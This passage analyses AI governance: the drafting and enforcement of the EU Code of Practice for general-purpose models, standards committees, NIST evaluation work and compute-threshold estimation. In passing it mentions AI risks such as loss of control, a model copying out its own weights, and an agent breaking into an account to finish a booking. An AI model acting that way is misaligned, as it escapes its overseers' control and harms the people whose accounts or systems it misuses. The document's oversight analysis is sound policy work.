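The argument about membership matters mainly if different people would write a different standard, and the evidence that they would is mostly indirect. ANEC's support for EN 18286 may mean that its experts changed the text, but national bodies also demanded changes, and the committee might have added the same consumer protections without ANEC.

The FDA's panel on sulfites is somewhat better evidence because it changed its recommendation after a public meeting, although nobody can tell which participants persuaded it. The complaint of bias in EPA's woodstove negotiation supports the same conclusion, but it came from a single commenter.

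Who takes part probably matters least when members can check a claim for themselves, and more when they have to choose between kinds of error. A supplier of hiring software may worry most about the cost of testing, while a trade union worries about qualified applicants whom the software rejects, so the two can honestly prefer different thresholds.

Researchers could test this by tracing changes between drafts and recording who proposed each change, whether it made a requirement stricter and whether the committee accepted it. If the committee accepted 60 per cent of companies' comments and 20 per cent of comments from civil society, that would suggest unequal influence, though researchers would have to check whether the companies' comments were better. They could then compare committees with different memberships that worked on similar subjects. Nobody outside JTC 21 can do this properly for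 the AI standards while the affiliations, minutes and responses to comments remain confidential.

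## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI models got a detailed guide to their duties under the AI Act without waiting for JTC 21. Thirteen independent experts finished the guide in July 2025, and the duties began on 2 August. About 1,000 people took part in discussions of the experts' drafts, but none of them had a vote on the text.

The code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls "systemic risk".

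### Who wrote the code and who could only comment

The Commission's AI Office appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs. It selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Nine of the 13 wrote the safety chapter, published as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

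The chairs of the code could keep a sentence that most participants disliked, whereas a standards committee can publish a document only if enough national bodies accept it. The chairs' method resembled the single negotiating text that mediators use, except that the chairs did not need the participants to accept the result.

AI developers still had leverage that other participants, such as charities, lacked, because they could refuse to sign. Signing is voluntary, and the code would have been of little use if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all refused. The chairs therefore had good reason to listen to developers even without a vote.

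### From the call to the final text

| Date | Step | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office calls for participants | 427, in a consultation that closed in September |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary, with nearly 1,000 participants | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 354 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 336 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Due by 30 March |
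| 10 July 2025 | Final text | |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission confirms the code as a way to show compliance | |

The participants divided into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and managing it within a company. After each draft the groups met online, where participants could speak, question the chairs and answer polls. They also had two weeks to comment in writing, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

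Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission promised to share the minutes with everyone in the plenary. The chairs also presented their work to the AI Board, which represents the member states, and to a working group of the European Parliament.

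The second draft came 35 days after the first. If participants used their full two weeks to comment, the chairs had about three weeks to read 354 submissions, roughly 17 a day, and rewrite the text. The third draft then appeared about three weeks late, and the final text came ten weeks after its legal deadline of 2 May 2025.

The Commission and the AI Board then had to decide whether the code was adequate. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the Commission confirmed its adequacy on 1 August. This was a political check on the experts' work, but it came in the three weeks between the code's publication and the day the duties began. Rejecting the code then would have left companies without one to follow.

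### Which risks count as systemic

According to the law firm DLA Piper, the first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; the use of AI to automate AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

By the third draft, the list had shrunk to four risks. The chairs had made automated AI research part of loss of control and moved discrimination to another list. A company must assess a risk on that separate list only if it can reasonably foresee the risk and the risk is specific to the most advanced models. The second draft had renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight", and the chairs restored the old name because participants found it clearer.

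The chairs said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities", a phrase from the Act's definition of systemic risk. They considered some of the discarded risks serious but thought other parts of the Act, or other laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt with them better.

This is a reasonable reading of the Act. A small, outdated model can reject women's job applications on a large scale, so discrimination is not specific to the most advanced models. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so it is odd to leave discrimination off the main list. More data on how often models discriminate would not settle which law should deal with discrimination.

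A company had to define measurable levels for each of the four listed risks, including at least one level it would consider unacceptable, but doing so for other risks was optional. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said the code's safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, and gave the narrower range of risks as one example. The final text kept the list of four.

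### Who tests a model before its release

The first draft asked companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or outside evaluators. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the AI Act does not provide for such external audits.

Some participants objected to the second draft's version, saying there were not yet enough competent evaluators. Others worried that evaluators might not protect trade secrets or that the AI Office would test models itself. Participants also asked when a new model would be similar enough to an existing one to need no outside assessment.

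In the third draft, the chairs kept the duty but accommodated most of these objections. Companies had to obtain an independent assessment before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". They could choose their own assessor, provided it was qualified, and reject anyone who refused to keep commercial information confidential. The duty would start only on 2 November 2025, to give companies time to find assessors. A company that searched and found nobody suitable could go ahead without an assessment, but had to take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

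Someone could have checked whether enough evaluators existed by counting the organisations able to test whether a model can, for example, help with biological weapons, and comparing their capacity with the number of models due for release. The chairs' published explanation contains no such count. It gives companies a grace period instead, and readers cannot tell whether that period was too short or unnecessary.

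The exemption for similar models applied only if the new model scored no higher than the older one on any relevant test and had no additional capabilities. If the older model scored 40 per cent on a test of dangerous biological knowledge and the new one scored 41, the company needed an outside assessor. The exemption would therefore help a company release a cheaper version of an existing model, but seldom a more capable one. However, the older model could have been released before 2 May 2025, in which case outsiders might never have assessed it.

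Neither side got all it wanted. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the third draft's rules because they made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Technology industry bodies still called the assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

### How quickly to report a serious incident

Nearly everyone agreed that companies should report serious incidents, but participants wanted clearer deadlines than the second draft offered. They also objected to a passage telling companies to focus on incidents that were easier to identify, which would have given companies little reason to look for the others.

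The third draft set a different deadline for each kind of harm, counting from the day the company learns of the incident or of its model's involvement:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity incident, or if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the model copies them out itself
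- 10 days for grave physical harm to a person
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

The chairs said they had adapted the AI Act's reporting rules for high-risk systems. They also extended how long companies must keep their records from 12 months to 36, because participants thought 12 was too short.

Borrowing the deadlines from existing law made agreement easier, since nobody had to show how dangerous the models were, but the deadlines may not suit general-purpose models. Another problem is that the clock starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time. The draft listed ways of finding incidents, such as analysing logs or reading police and media reports, but let companies choose methods that fitted their business.

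### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. At least one early signatory, Accexible, was no longer on the list, and the Commission gives no reason on its page.

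xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business, citing Reuters. The company therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements in both areas.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of the main Chinese developers, have not signed either, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

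Kaplan had a point about scope, since the Act does not explicitly require developers to hire outside evaluators. But it does require developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and the code is only one way to show that they have done so. Meta must still comply with the Act and can propose another way to show it, but it will have to persuade the AI Office without relying on a text that the Commission has already accepted.

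Bertuzzi reports that signing was expected to bring lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If the benefits are large, calling the code "voluntary" is slightly misleading, but Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline.

### From signature to enforcement

The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the signatories set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently.

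At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed monitoring models after their release. According to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the AI Office said that data on how people use a model can be used to assess its risks. It would also allow companies to rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. A company might use such a clause to argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because a rival already sells a similar one.

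This interpretation could matter as much as many of the changes between drafts. If every company could cite its rivals to justify a release, they could all release models that none would have considered acceptable alone. Yet the taskforce consists of signatories and the AI Office, so the charities and academics who commented on the drafts are apparently not members. They can only read the AI Office's report of the meeting once it is published.

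Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its practices matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the office expects developers to have either signed the code or complied in another way. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions.

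In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Both companies had signed the code, so signing did not protect them from questions. The request suggests that the Commission had not learned everything it wanted from the companies' own reports, although some of the incidents may not have met the code's definition of "serious".

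Three civil society organisations, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to enforce the code fully. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, says the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including test results. This is a fair criticism of the code's design, because even when experts write a reporting duty well, the AI Office needs staff who can tell whether a report is true.

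As of December 2026, the Commission has clarified the code's text through the taskforce and guidance, but it does not appear to have revised the code.

### Objections to the drafting procedure

The separate workshops gave developers more contact with the chairs than other participants had. The Commission justified this by calling developers the code's "main addressees", and they do know best which measures they can carry out. But a workshop also lets them argue against a measure without critics present, and critics who read the minutes later can't respond as effectively as they could have during the discussion. The chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They did so in the last drafting round, after most of the code's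 structure was in place.

The chairs' explanations suggest that developers' concerns had some effect. The second draft would have required companies to assess whether they were following their own safety frameworks. Many participants, "in particular providers", said this would create too much paperwork, and the chairs dropped it. They also dropped a fixed six-month cycle for retesting models, and required companies to publish their safety frameworks only where necessary to assess or reduce risk. But developers did not get everything they wanted, since other changes made the code stricter, such as requiring companies to keep incident records for longer. A change is also not necessarily wrong because a company supported it.

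It is harder to judge whether the third draft weakened protection for whistleblowers. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought it had. The chairs replied that restating the EU's whistleblower directive in different words could create legal confusion. They moved the reference to the directive into the explanatory text and added a short promise not to retaliate. That promise would also cover companies with fewer than 50 employees, to which the directive does not apply. The shorter text could therefore protect some additional people, although it gave less detail about how.

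It is difficult to find out how the chairs treated any particular comment, and participants could not always learn why their own suggestions were dropped. In the third draft, the chairs explained the main changes in notes after most commitments, but they attributed objections to "stakeholders" or "some stakeholders" and rarely said how many had raised them or what evidence they had offered. The editor of EN 18286, by contrast, proposed an answer to each of 1,288 comments, but the committee's answers remain confidential, while anyone can read the chairs' notes. The chairs could have combined the advantages of both approaches by publishing a table of the main objections, the evidence for each and their replies.

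The drafting schedule made this worse. The chairs acknowledged in March 2025 that they needed more time for consultation and deliberation. But the third draft was the last that participants could comment on in writing, so nobody outside the process could point out a mistake introduced in the final revision until the code was finished.

A more fundamental objection is that the experts, whom nobody elected, made political choices. Deciding that discrimination belongs on a secondary list, for example, is not a purely technical judgement. The best reply is that they worked within a law that elected politicians had passed, and that the Commission and the member states could have rejected the code. The experts also avoided one political decision by largely letting each company decide how much risk is acceptable, although companies have the most to gain from a lenient answer.

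The Commission stressed that independent experts wrote the drafts, but when the final text appeared, Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen called it "Co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Both descriptions are partly true. The experts' independence is a reason to trust their judgement of the evidence, whereas companies are more likely to sign a code that is aligned with their needs.

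### Speed and precision compared with EN 18286

| | Code of practice | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Call for participants, July 2024 | First request from the Commission, May 2023 |
| **First draft open to wide comment** | November 2024 | October 2025 |
| **Final text** | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| **Commission's acceptance** | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| **Total time** | 12 months | 41 months |

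The absence of voting explains only a small part of why the code was finished faster than EN 18286. The committee took about 29 months to produce a draft of the standard for enquiry, while the code's chairs produced their first draft in under four months. EN 18286 then went through the enquiry, a rejection, corrections and the formal vote in less than nine months, while the chairs took nearly eight months to get from their first draft to their last.

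The chairs had several advantages in drafting the code. There were 13 of them instead of hundreds, and the AI Act was final when they began. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that the chairs could also borrow from safety practices the developers had already adopted. They were writing the safety chapter for a handful of companies, whereas EN 18286 has to work for a hospital software firm as well as a large bank's supplier. The code also carries less legal weight, since it does not give a presumption of conformity.

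Some of the code's requirements are very specific, such as the incident deadlines. The third draft also required unreleased model weights to be protected against well-resourced non-state attackers, to level SL3 on a security scale developed by the research organisation RAND.

The code is much less specific about how dangerous a model may be. Suppose two companies measure how much their models help a biology graduate with the steps of making a pathogen. One treats a 20 per cent improvement over an internet search as unacceptable, and the other sets its limit at 100 per cent. Both limits are measurable, and both companies could write a justification. The second draft would have required a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", but the chairs removed this because it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define their own levels. Removing the requirement made the text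 consistent, but did not explain why companies should have so much freedom.

The chairs also removed the second draft's performance indicators, in several cases because companies could have met them without doing the underlying work. One indicator counted the hours engineers spent trying to bring out a model's full abilities, but a company could easily have logged the hours and learned little. Removing bad measures was sensible, but it left the AI Office to judge whether the work was "state-of-the-art" or "appropriate".

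Those words would probably have caused trouble in a JTC 21 standard, because the Commission's checklist for such standards rules out wording that leaves room for arbitrary choices. The Commission nevertheless found the code adequate. In October 2026, more than 15 months after the final text, it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed checklist. The code's drafters had saved time partly by leaving such details for later.

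In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the wide discretion companies have under the AI Act, and the industry's role in setting standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents, which act with little human supervision. They also credit the code with demanding extensive measures against misuse, which they find the Act itself covers relatively little. The code's chairs expected to update it as the technology changed, and described it as a possible bridge until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists.

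## Whether consensus committees can set safety requirements for the most capable AI models

A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would have to come from a consensus committee such as JTC 21. To be useful for safety, it would need to specify how developers test a model for dangerous abilities and what they must do if they find any. The argument for giving a committee this job has four premises:

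1. Drafters can state the requirement precisely enough for two competent testers to reach the same verdict on the same model.
2. The people who hold the evidence take part and share it.
3. The committee finishes the text before it is obsolete.
4. Members can agree on the text without emptying it of content.

If all four are true, the committee's text should be better than anything a regulator or developer could write alone, and companies should be more willing to follow it. If any is false, the document may still be useful, for instance as a shared vocabulary, but it will do little to make models safer.

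### Getting the same verdict from two testers

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act gives no parameters, metrics or acceptable limits for robustness. A tester has to decide which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system should withstand, and both decisions depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model.

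They compare two published studies of AI systems that read medical images. One system looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its researchers attacked it with six kinds of manipulated image. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both groups used the same type of neural network and the same score, but their tests looked for different weaknesses. If a standard only required suppliers to test for robustness, the X-ray supplier could test with manipulated images, pass, and sell a system that fails on patients from another country.

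*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy is not as simple as it sounds. It discusses an app claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. If 20 people in 10,000 have melanoma, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99.8 per cent of the time but finds no cancers. A program that finds 18 of the 20 but wrongly alarms 500 healthy people is far more useful, even though it is right only about 95 per cent of the time.

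A committee could fix this by requiring separate figures for missed cancers and false alarms. It would then have to decide how many of each to allow. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say scientists generally don't agree on acceptable thresholds, error rates and trade-offs. They expect the European standard on accuracy to deal mainly with procedure and to leave these choices to the companies.

Both papers analyse the law and the technical literature. Neither had assessors try out a draft standard, so they show that assessors could reach different verdicts but not how often they would. Both are also about high-risk systems. The problem is in one way worse for the most capable models, because both papers propose choosing tests according to a system's purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. But a safety requirement can name one danger, such as helping a novice make a pathogen,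 which supplies much of the context that a word like "robust" lacks.

Laboratories can reduce the problem of randomness by testing a model more times. Bisconti and Galisai note that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so they define a reproducible test as one whose result stays stable within stated limits. Suppose a standard allows a model to complete at most 20 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model's true rate is 16 per cent. If two laboratories each make 100 attempts, one will pass the model and the other will fail it about one time in five. With 1,000 attempts each, they will almost never disagree.

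Two laboratories can also disagree because they are measuring different things. According to Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance in February 2026 that separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure usually matters more for safety, since a malicious user will not stick to the benchmark questions.

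### Leaving the limit to someone else

A committee can't determine from better statistics whether 20 per cent is the right limit. One response is for it to standardise the test and let somebody else set the limit. Bisconti and Galisai would have general AI standards define families of tests and the evidence that companies must keep, while specialists in each sector would add the thresholds. A hospital standard and a railway standard could then use the same robustness tests with quite different pass marks. Tamponi and colleagues propose a similar layered arrangement.

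Letting each sector decide how much risk to accept works well for AI that reads X-rays, because medicine already has regulators and professional bodies that are used to deciding how many missed diagnoses are tolerable. Models that might help someone build a weapon don't belong to a sector with equivalent bodies. The EU's code of practice largely leaves each company to set its own limit on acceptable risk, but a legislature or regulator could set it instead, using the committee's test.

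That seems the most sensible division of labour, but as with heat pumps, a committee that controls the test still has some control over how strict the limit is. A regulator should see results from several existing models before setting the limit.

### Getting evidence from developers

A standards committee can't order a company to hand over data, as a regulator sometimes can, so each developer decides what its delegate may tell the committee. Some participants in EPA's negotiations withheld information, and AI developers have at least as much reason to do so, since their test results could help competitors, critics or a regulator.

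Some of the secrecy is justified. If a committee published its test questions on dangerous biology, developers could train models on them, and a few readers might learn something harmful. NIST started a programme in July 2026 that deals with part of this problem, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Outside specialists supply test data, which NIST withholds from the developers who submit models for testing. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

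A committee could use hidden tests of this kind without every member seeing the questions, provided the members trusted whoever wrote them. But they only produce new evidence about the models that developers choose to submit, and do not reveal what a developer found in its own laboratory and decided not to mention.

A documentation standard might help more in the long run. If it required developers to record failed tests in a fixed format, the committee writing the next standard would have evidence to use. However, developers would not have to show those records to anyone unless a law or contract required it.

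### Finishing before the text is obsolete

ISO and IEC international standards typically take 24 to 36 months to develop, according to Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*. Standards from the IEEE, an engineers' association, take 18 to 48 months. EN 18286 took 41 months. Tamponi and colleagues warn that AI benchmarks can become obsolete within months. If a committee chose the best available test at the start of a 30-month project, and the test stayed useful for a year, the test would be out of date 18 months before the standard was published.

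How much this matters depends on why the test is obsolete. Often, every new model scores close to the maximum on a benchmark, so the results no longer separate them. This is less serious for a test of dangerous knowledge, because the test still flags a model that answers every question, even if it can't show how much more dangerous that model is than last year's.

Leaked questions are a bigger problem when the test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. A developer could train a model to refuse exactly those requests without learning how it handles others.

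An old test can also miss what new models do. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* cites computer scientist Sayash Kapoor's view that earlier tests of AI agents checked only the final outcome, such as whether an agent had booked a flight. An agent that broke into someone's account to pay for the ticket would pass such a test.

Committees can promise to revise a standard on a fixed schedule, but each revision has to go through the committee too. If that takes 18 months, a test that stays useful for only 12 will be outdated before the revision is finished. Tamponi and colleagues suggest putting the lasting principles in the standard and keeping recommended tests in a separate repository. The European standards organisations would maintain the repository, and companies could propose new methods and report how well the old ones worked.

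The weakness of this idea is that the companies' contributions would be only informative until the organisations officially updated their recommendations, so a company that adopted a better test early would gain no legal protection from it. Giving new tests immediate legal effect would fix that, but somebody would have to approve them without the full consensus procedure. A small panel of independent evaluators could do this under rules the committee had agreed in advance. The national bodies would lose their vote on individual tests, and some would surely object.

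### How NIST's zero drafts work

Another way to save time is to give the committee a good draft at the start. NIST announced a pilot of this approach, called "zero drafts", in March 2025. NIST describes the procedure as follows:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which ones matter most, how broad each should be and what existing work to build on.
2. It chooses a topic and publishes a concept paper or outline.
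3. After receiving comments, it writes a first full draft.
4. It revises the draft through further rounds of comment.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard.

The standards body then follows its usual procedure and can change anything. NIST hopes that the committee will reach consensus sooner because it starts with a thorough text. It also wants to hear from people who would never join a standards committee. They can send an email or attend a listening session, which takes much less effort than years of meetings. However, every written suggestion becomes part of the public record, so a developer can't share confidential test results this way.

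ISO/IEC JTC 1 says many of its proposals for new standards already come with preliminary drafts, and it has a separate process for adopting specifications that industry consortia have finished. NIST mainly adds a public consultation by an agency that does not sell AI.

NIST offered four topics and is pursuing two, according to *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by Dunietz, the head of its AI standards group. One is public documentation of models and datasets, and the other is testing and evaluation. NIST has set aside common terms for the parts of AI systems and technical measures against the risks of AI-generated content.

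The documentation draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out first, in July 2026, 16 months after the pilot began. It lists the information that developers should or could publish about a model or dataset. NIST took comments until 16 September and said the next version might be the last. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) confirms that the final draft is meant to go to a standards body. NIST has also released a detailed outline for testing and evaluation.

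As of December 2026, neither document appears to have reached a standards body, so nobody knows yet whether zero drafts save time. Even if ISO and IEC finished the documentation draft in their usual minimum of 24 months, the whole process would last more than 40 months, about as long as EN 18286 took. The pilot will be worthwhile only if it makes the committee stage much shorter or the text much better.

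The zero drafts also leave out the hardest questions. NIST wants topics that are "mature enough for standardization", a sensible rule that probably excludes most safety limits for the most capable models. Its planned document on testing will offer a general framework based on requirements that each organisation defines for itself, and will not focus on specific test methods. A company could follow the framework carefully and still choose a test its model was bound to pass.

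### A case where consensus worked

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that European standard-setting usually avoids hard questions about values. This is a bad sign for anyone who wants a committee to limit dangerous capabilities. But a group that wrote a format for describing AI systems agreed on a fairly precise text, and several of its members have published an account of how they did it.

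A bill of materials lists the parts of a product. Software companies use one to record the components in a program, so that they can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw in a component affects them. SPDX, a widely used format for such lists, became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021, but it could not properly describe datasets or trained models. In the same year, the open-source community behind SPDX formed a working group to add support for them.

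The group met online for an hour a week, and anyone could join. By May 2024, 92 people had taken part in its 82 meetings, 20 of them in more than six. It decided by consensus, and from April 2022 it posted recordings of its meetings online, whereas JTC 21 keeps even its minutes confidential.

Members considered 103 possible fields of information. They included a field only if it served the format's purpose, there was a way to represent it, and the group agreed that it was necessary. The group kept 36 fields and made 11 entries compulsory. It then published two trial versions and took comments for a year. Outsiders and members proposed 20 specific changes, and the group accepted 16. The finished format was published in April 2024.

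Rajbahadur and colleagues say disagreements were constant. Participants often wanted to add, remove or reword a field for vague or narrow reasons, and the group used its entry criteria to keep these debates short. People also left when their employers' priorities changed, so the group created a rotating core with authority to make decisions.

The group dropped about two-thirds of the candidates, many of them for a practical reason, although cutting so many could mean that consensus had removed much of the text's substance. Most organisations do not keep such detailed records, and more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lack a complete model card, the usual summary of a model's properties. A buyer can learn more from a short form if people fill it in and ignore longer ones.

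Discussion also made some of the text more precise. After someone at a conference asked whether users could search the energy consumption figures, the group replaced a free-text field with a structured one. Consensus doesn't have to make wording vaguer, at least when all the members want the document to work.

The treatment of bias is less encouraging. The group created a single field for known bias, which covers only documented biases, instead of listing the kinds of bias a developer should look for. A developer that never looked for bias can truthfully leave the field empty. That may be acceptable in an inventory, but a safety standard that worked the same way would reward developers for not testing.

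The group's members checked the format against the information that companies must supply to register a high-risk system under the AI Act. It could represent 13 of the 14 items, all except the relationship between the parties involved in testing, which an assessor might well want to know. A separate team at a large software company found that the format covered everything in the company's internal ethics and legal checklists. These results are good evidence that the format is useful, although people who helped write it did the first check.

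### Was the subject simply less contested?

A bill of materials tells a company what to record, and nothing the company records prevents it from selling its product. When committee members could not agree on a field, they could leave it for a later version and still publish something useful. A committee on dangerous capabilities cannot postpone the question of which capabilities are unacceptable in the same way, because answering it is the main reason for writing the standard.

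The group could also settle many of its arguments by checking the facts. For example, it could look at a few projects to see whether developers can supply a piece of information. But such checks cannot determine whether a 20 per cent improvement in a novice's ability to make a pathogen is acceptable.

People who disliked the result could also turn to CycloneDX, a rival format that covers AI models and that Rajbahadur and colleagues call a credible alternative. Members of JTC 21 who lose an argument have no second European committee to join, so they have more reason to keep arguing.

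Even this relatively easy subject changed quickly. Rajbahadur and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large general-purpose models had fundamentally changed what the format needed to record. The first version was less than two years old, and they were preparing a new one with fields for agents, what those agents can do and how developers have modified a model. The group can update the format fairly quickly because it is open and has its own publishing process, but its members also plan to submit their work to ISO, where later changes will probably take longer.

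### Current work on frontier models and agents

SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, has mostly worked on standards for AI in general. Its parent committee cites ISO/IEC 42001 and joint work with a health informatics committee as examples. The planned third part of SC 42's robustness series, ISO/IEC 24029-3, is expected to cover manipulated inputs and data that differ from the training data. Both subjects matter for frontier models, but Tamponi and colleagues think the series treats all neural networks alike and largely omits general-purpose models.

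The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body within NIST, evaluates frontier models and has a role in the administration's plans for testing them before release. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* describes the change.

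The Center works mainly on goals other than safety regulation. Secure deployment was one of five focus areas NIST (2026) listed for it in March 2026. The others were spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries.

It has nevertheless produced guidance that a standards committee could use. Its draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, was open for comment until the end of March. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Kristen Smith, 2026) explains that the draft tells evaluators to begin by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. The draft also warns that automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with verifiable answers, and work less well when the task keeps changing or a person is involved. This limitation matters for safety testing because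 someone planning an attack with a model's help would probably exchange messages with it for days.

On 24 November the Center asked for comments by 22 February on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, and developers' safety policies often depend on it. A shared method could make different companies' results comparable for the first time, but somebody would still have to decide how much uplift is acceptable.

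Guidance for testing agents is further behind. Head Topics reported in November that the government had no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in real-world settings. It also reported that the Center had stopped publishing research, had no permanent director and had a $10 million annual budget. The draft on uplift came out later that month, so the Center has not stopped publishing guidance altogether. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House, partly because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

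The Center has an advantage over a consensus committee because it can publish a precise test method without winning a vote, even if some companies dislike the method. But companies are free to ignore its guidance, and an administration that found a method inconvenient could withdraw it much more easily than it could withdraw a standard owned by a private body.

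## How rules for reporting training compute could be agreed

Training compute looks like an easier subject for a committee than dangerous abilities, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. But developers can count operations in more than one way, so a company with a model near the threshold can put it on either side by choosing a different method.

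### Two ways to estimate the same training run

One method starts from the design of the model. A language model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. This gives a simple formula for a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token:

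compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 120 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. If the developer also used an AI model to write some of the training text, and this took a further 10 per cent, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

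Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on average. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If 4,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, run for 77 days, they perform 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP at 38 per cent. The company would have to notify the European Commission only in the second case, because the threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

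The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow companies to use either method. The Commission itself had to guess at utilisation when it estimated the training compute of one small language model. It took 370,000 chip-hours from the developer's published description, assumed 50 per cent utilisation, and got 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35 per cent, the answer would have been 4.6 × 10^23.

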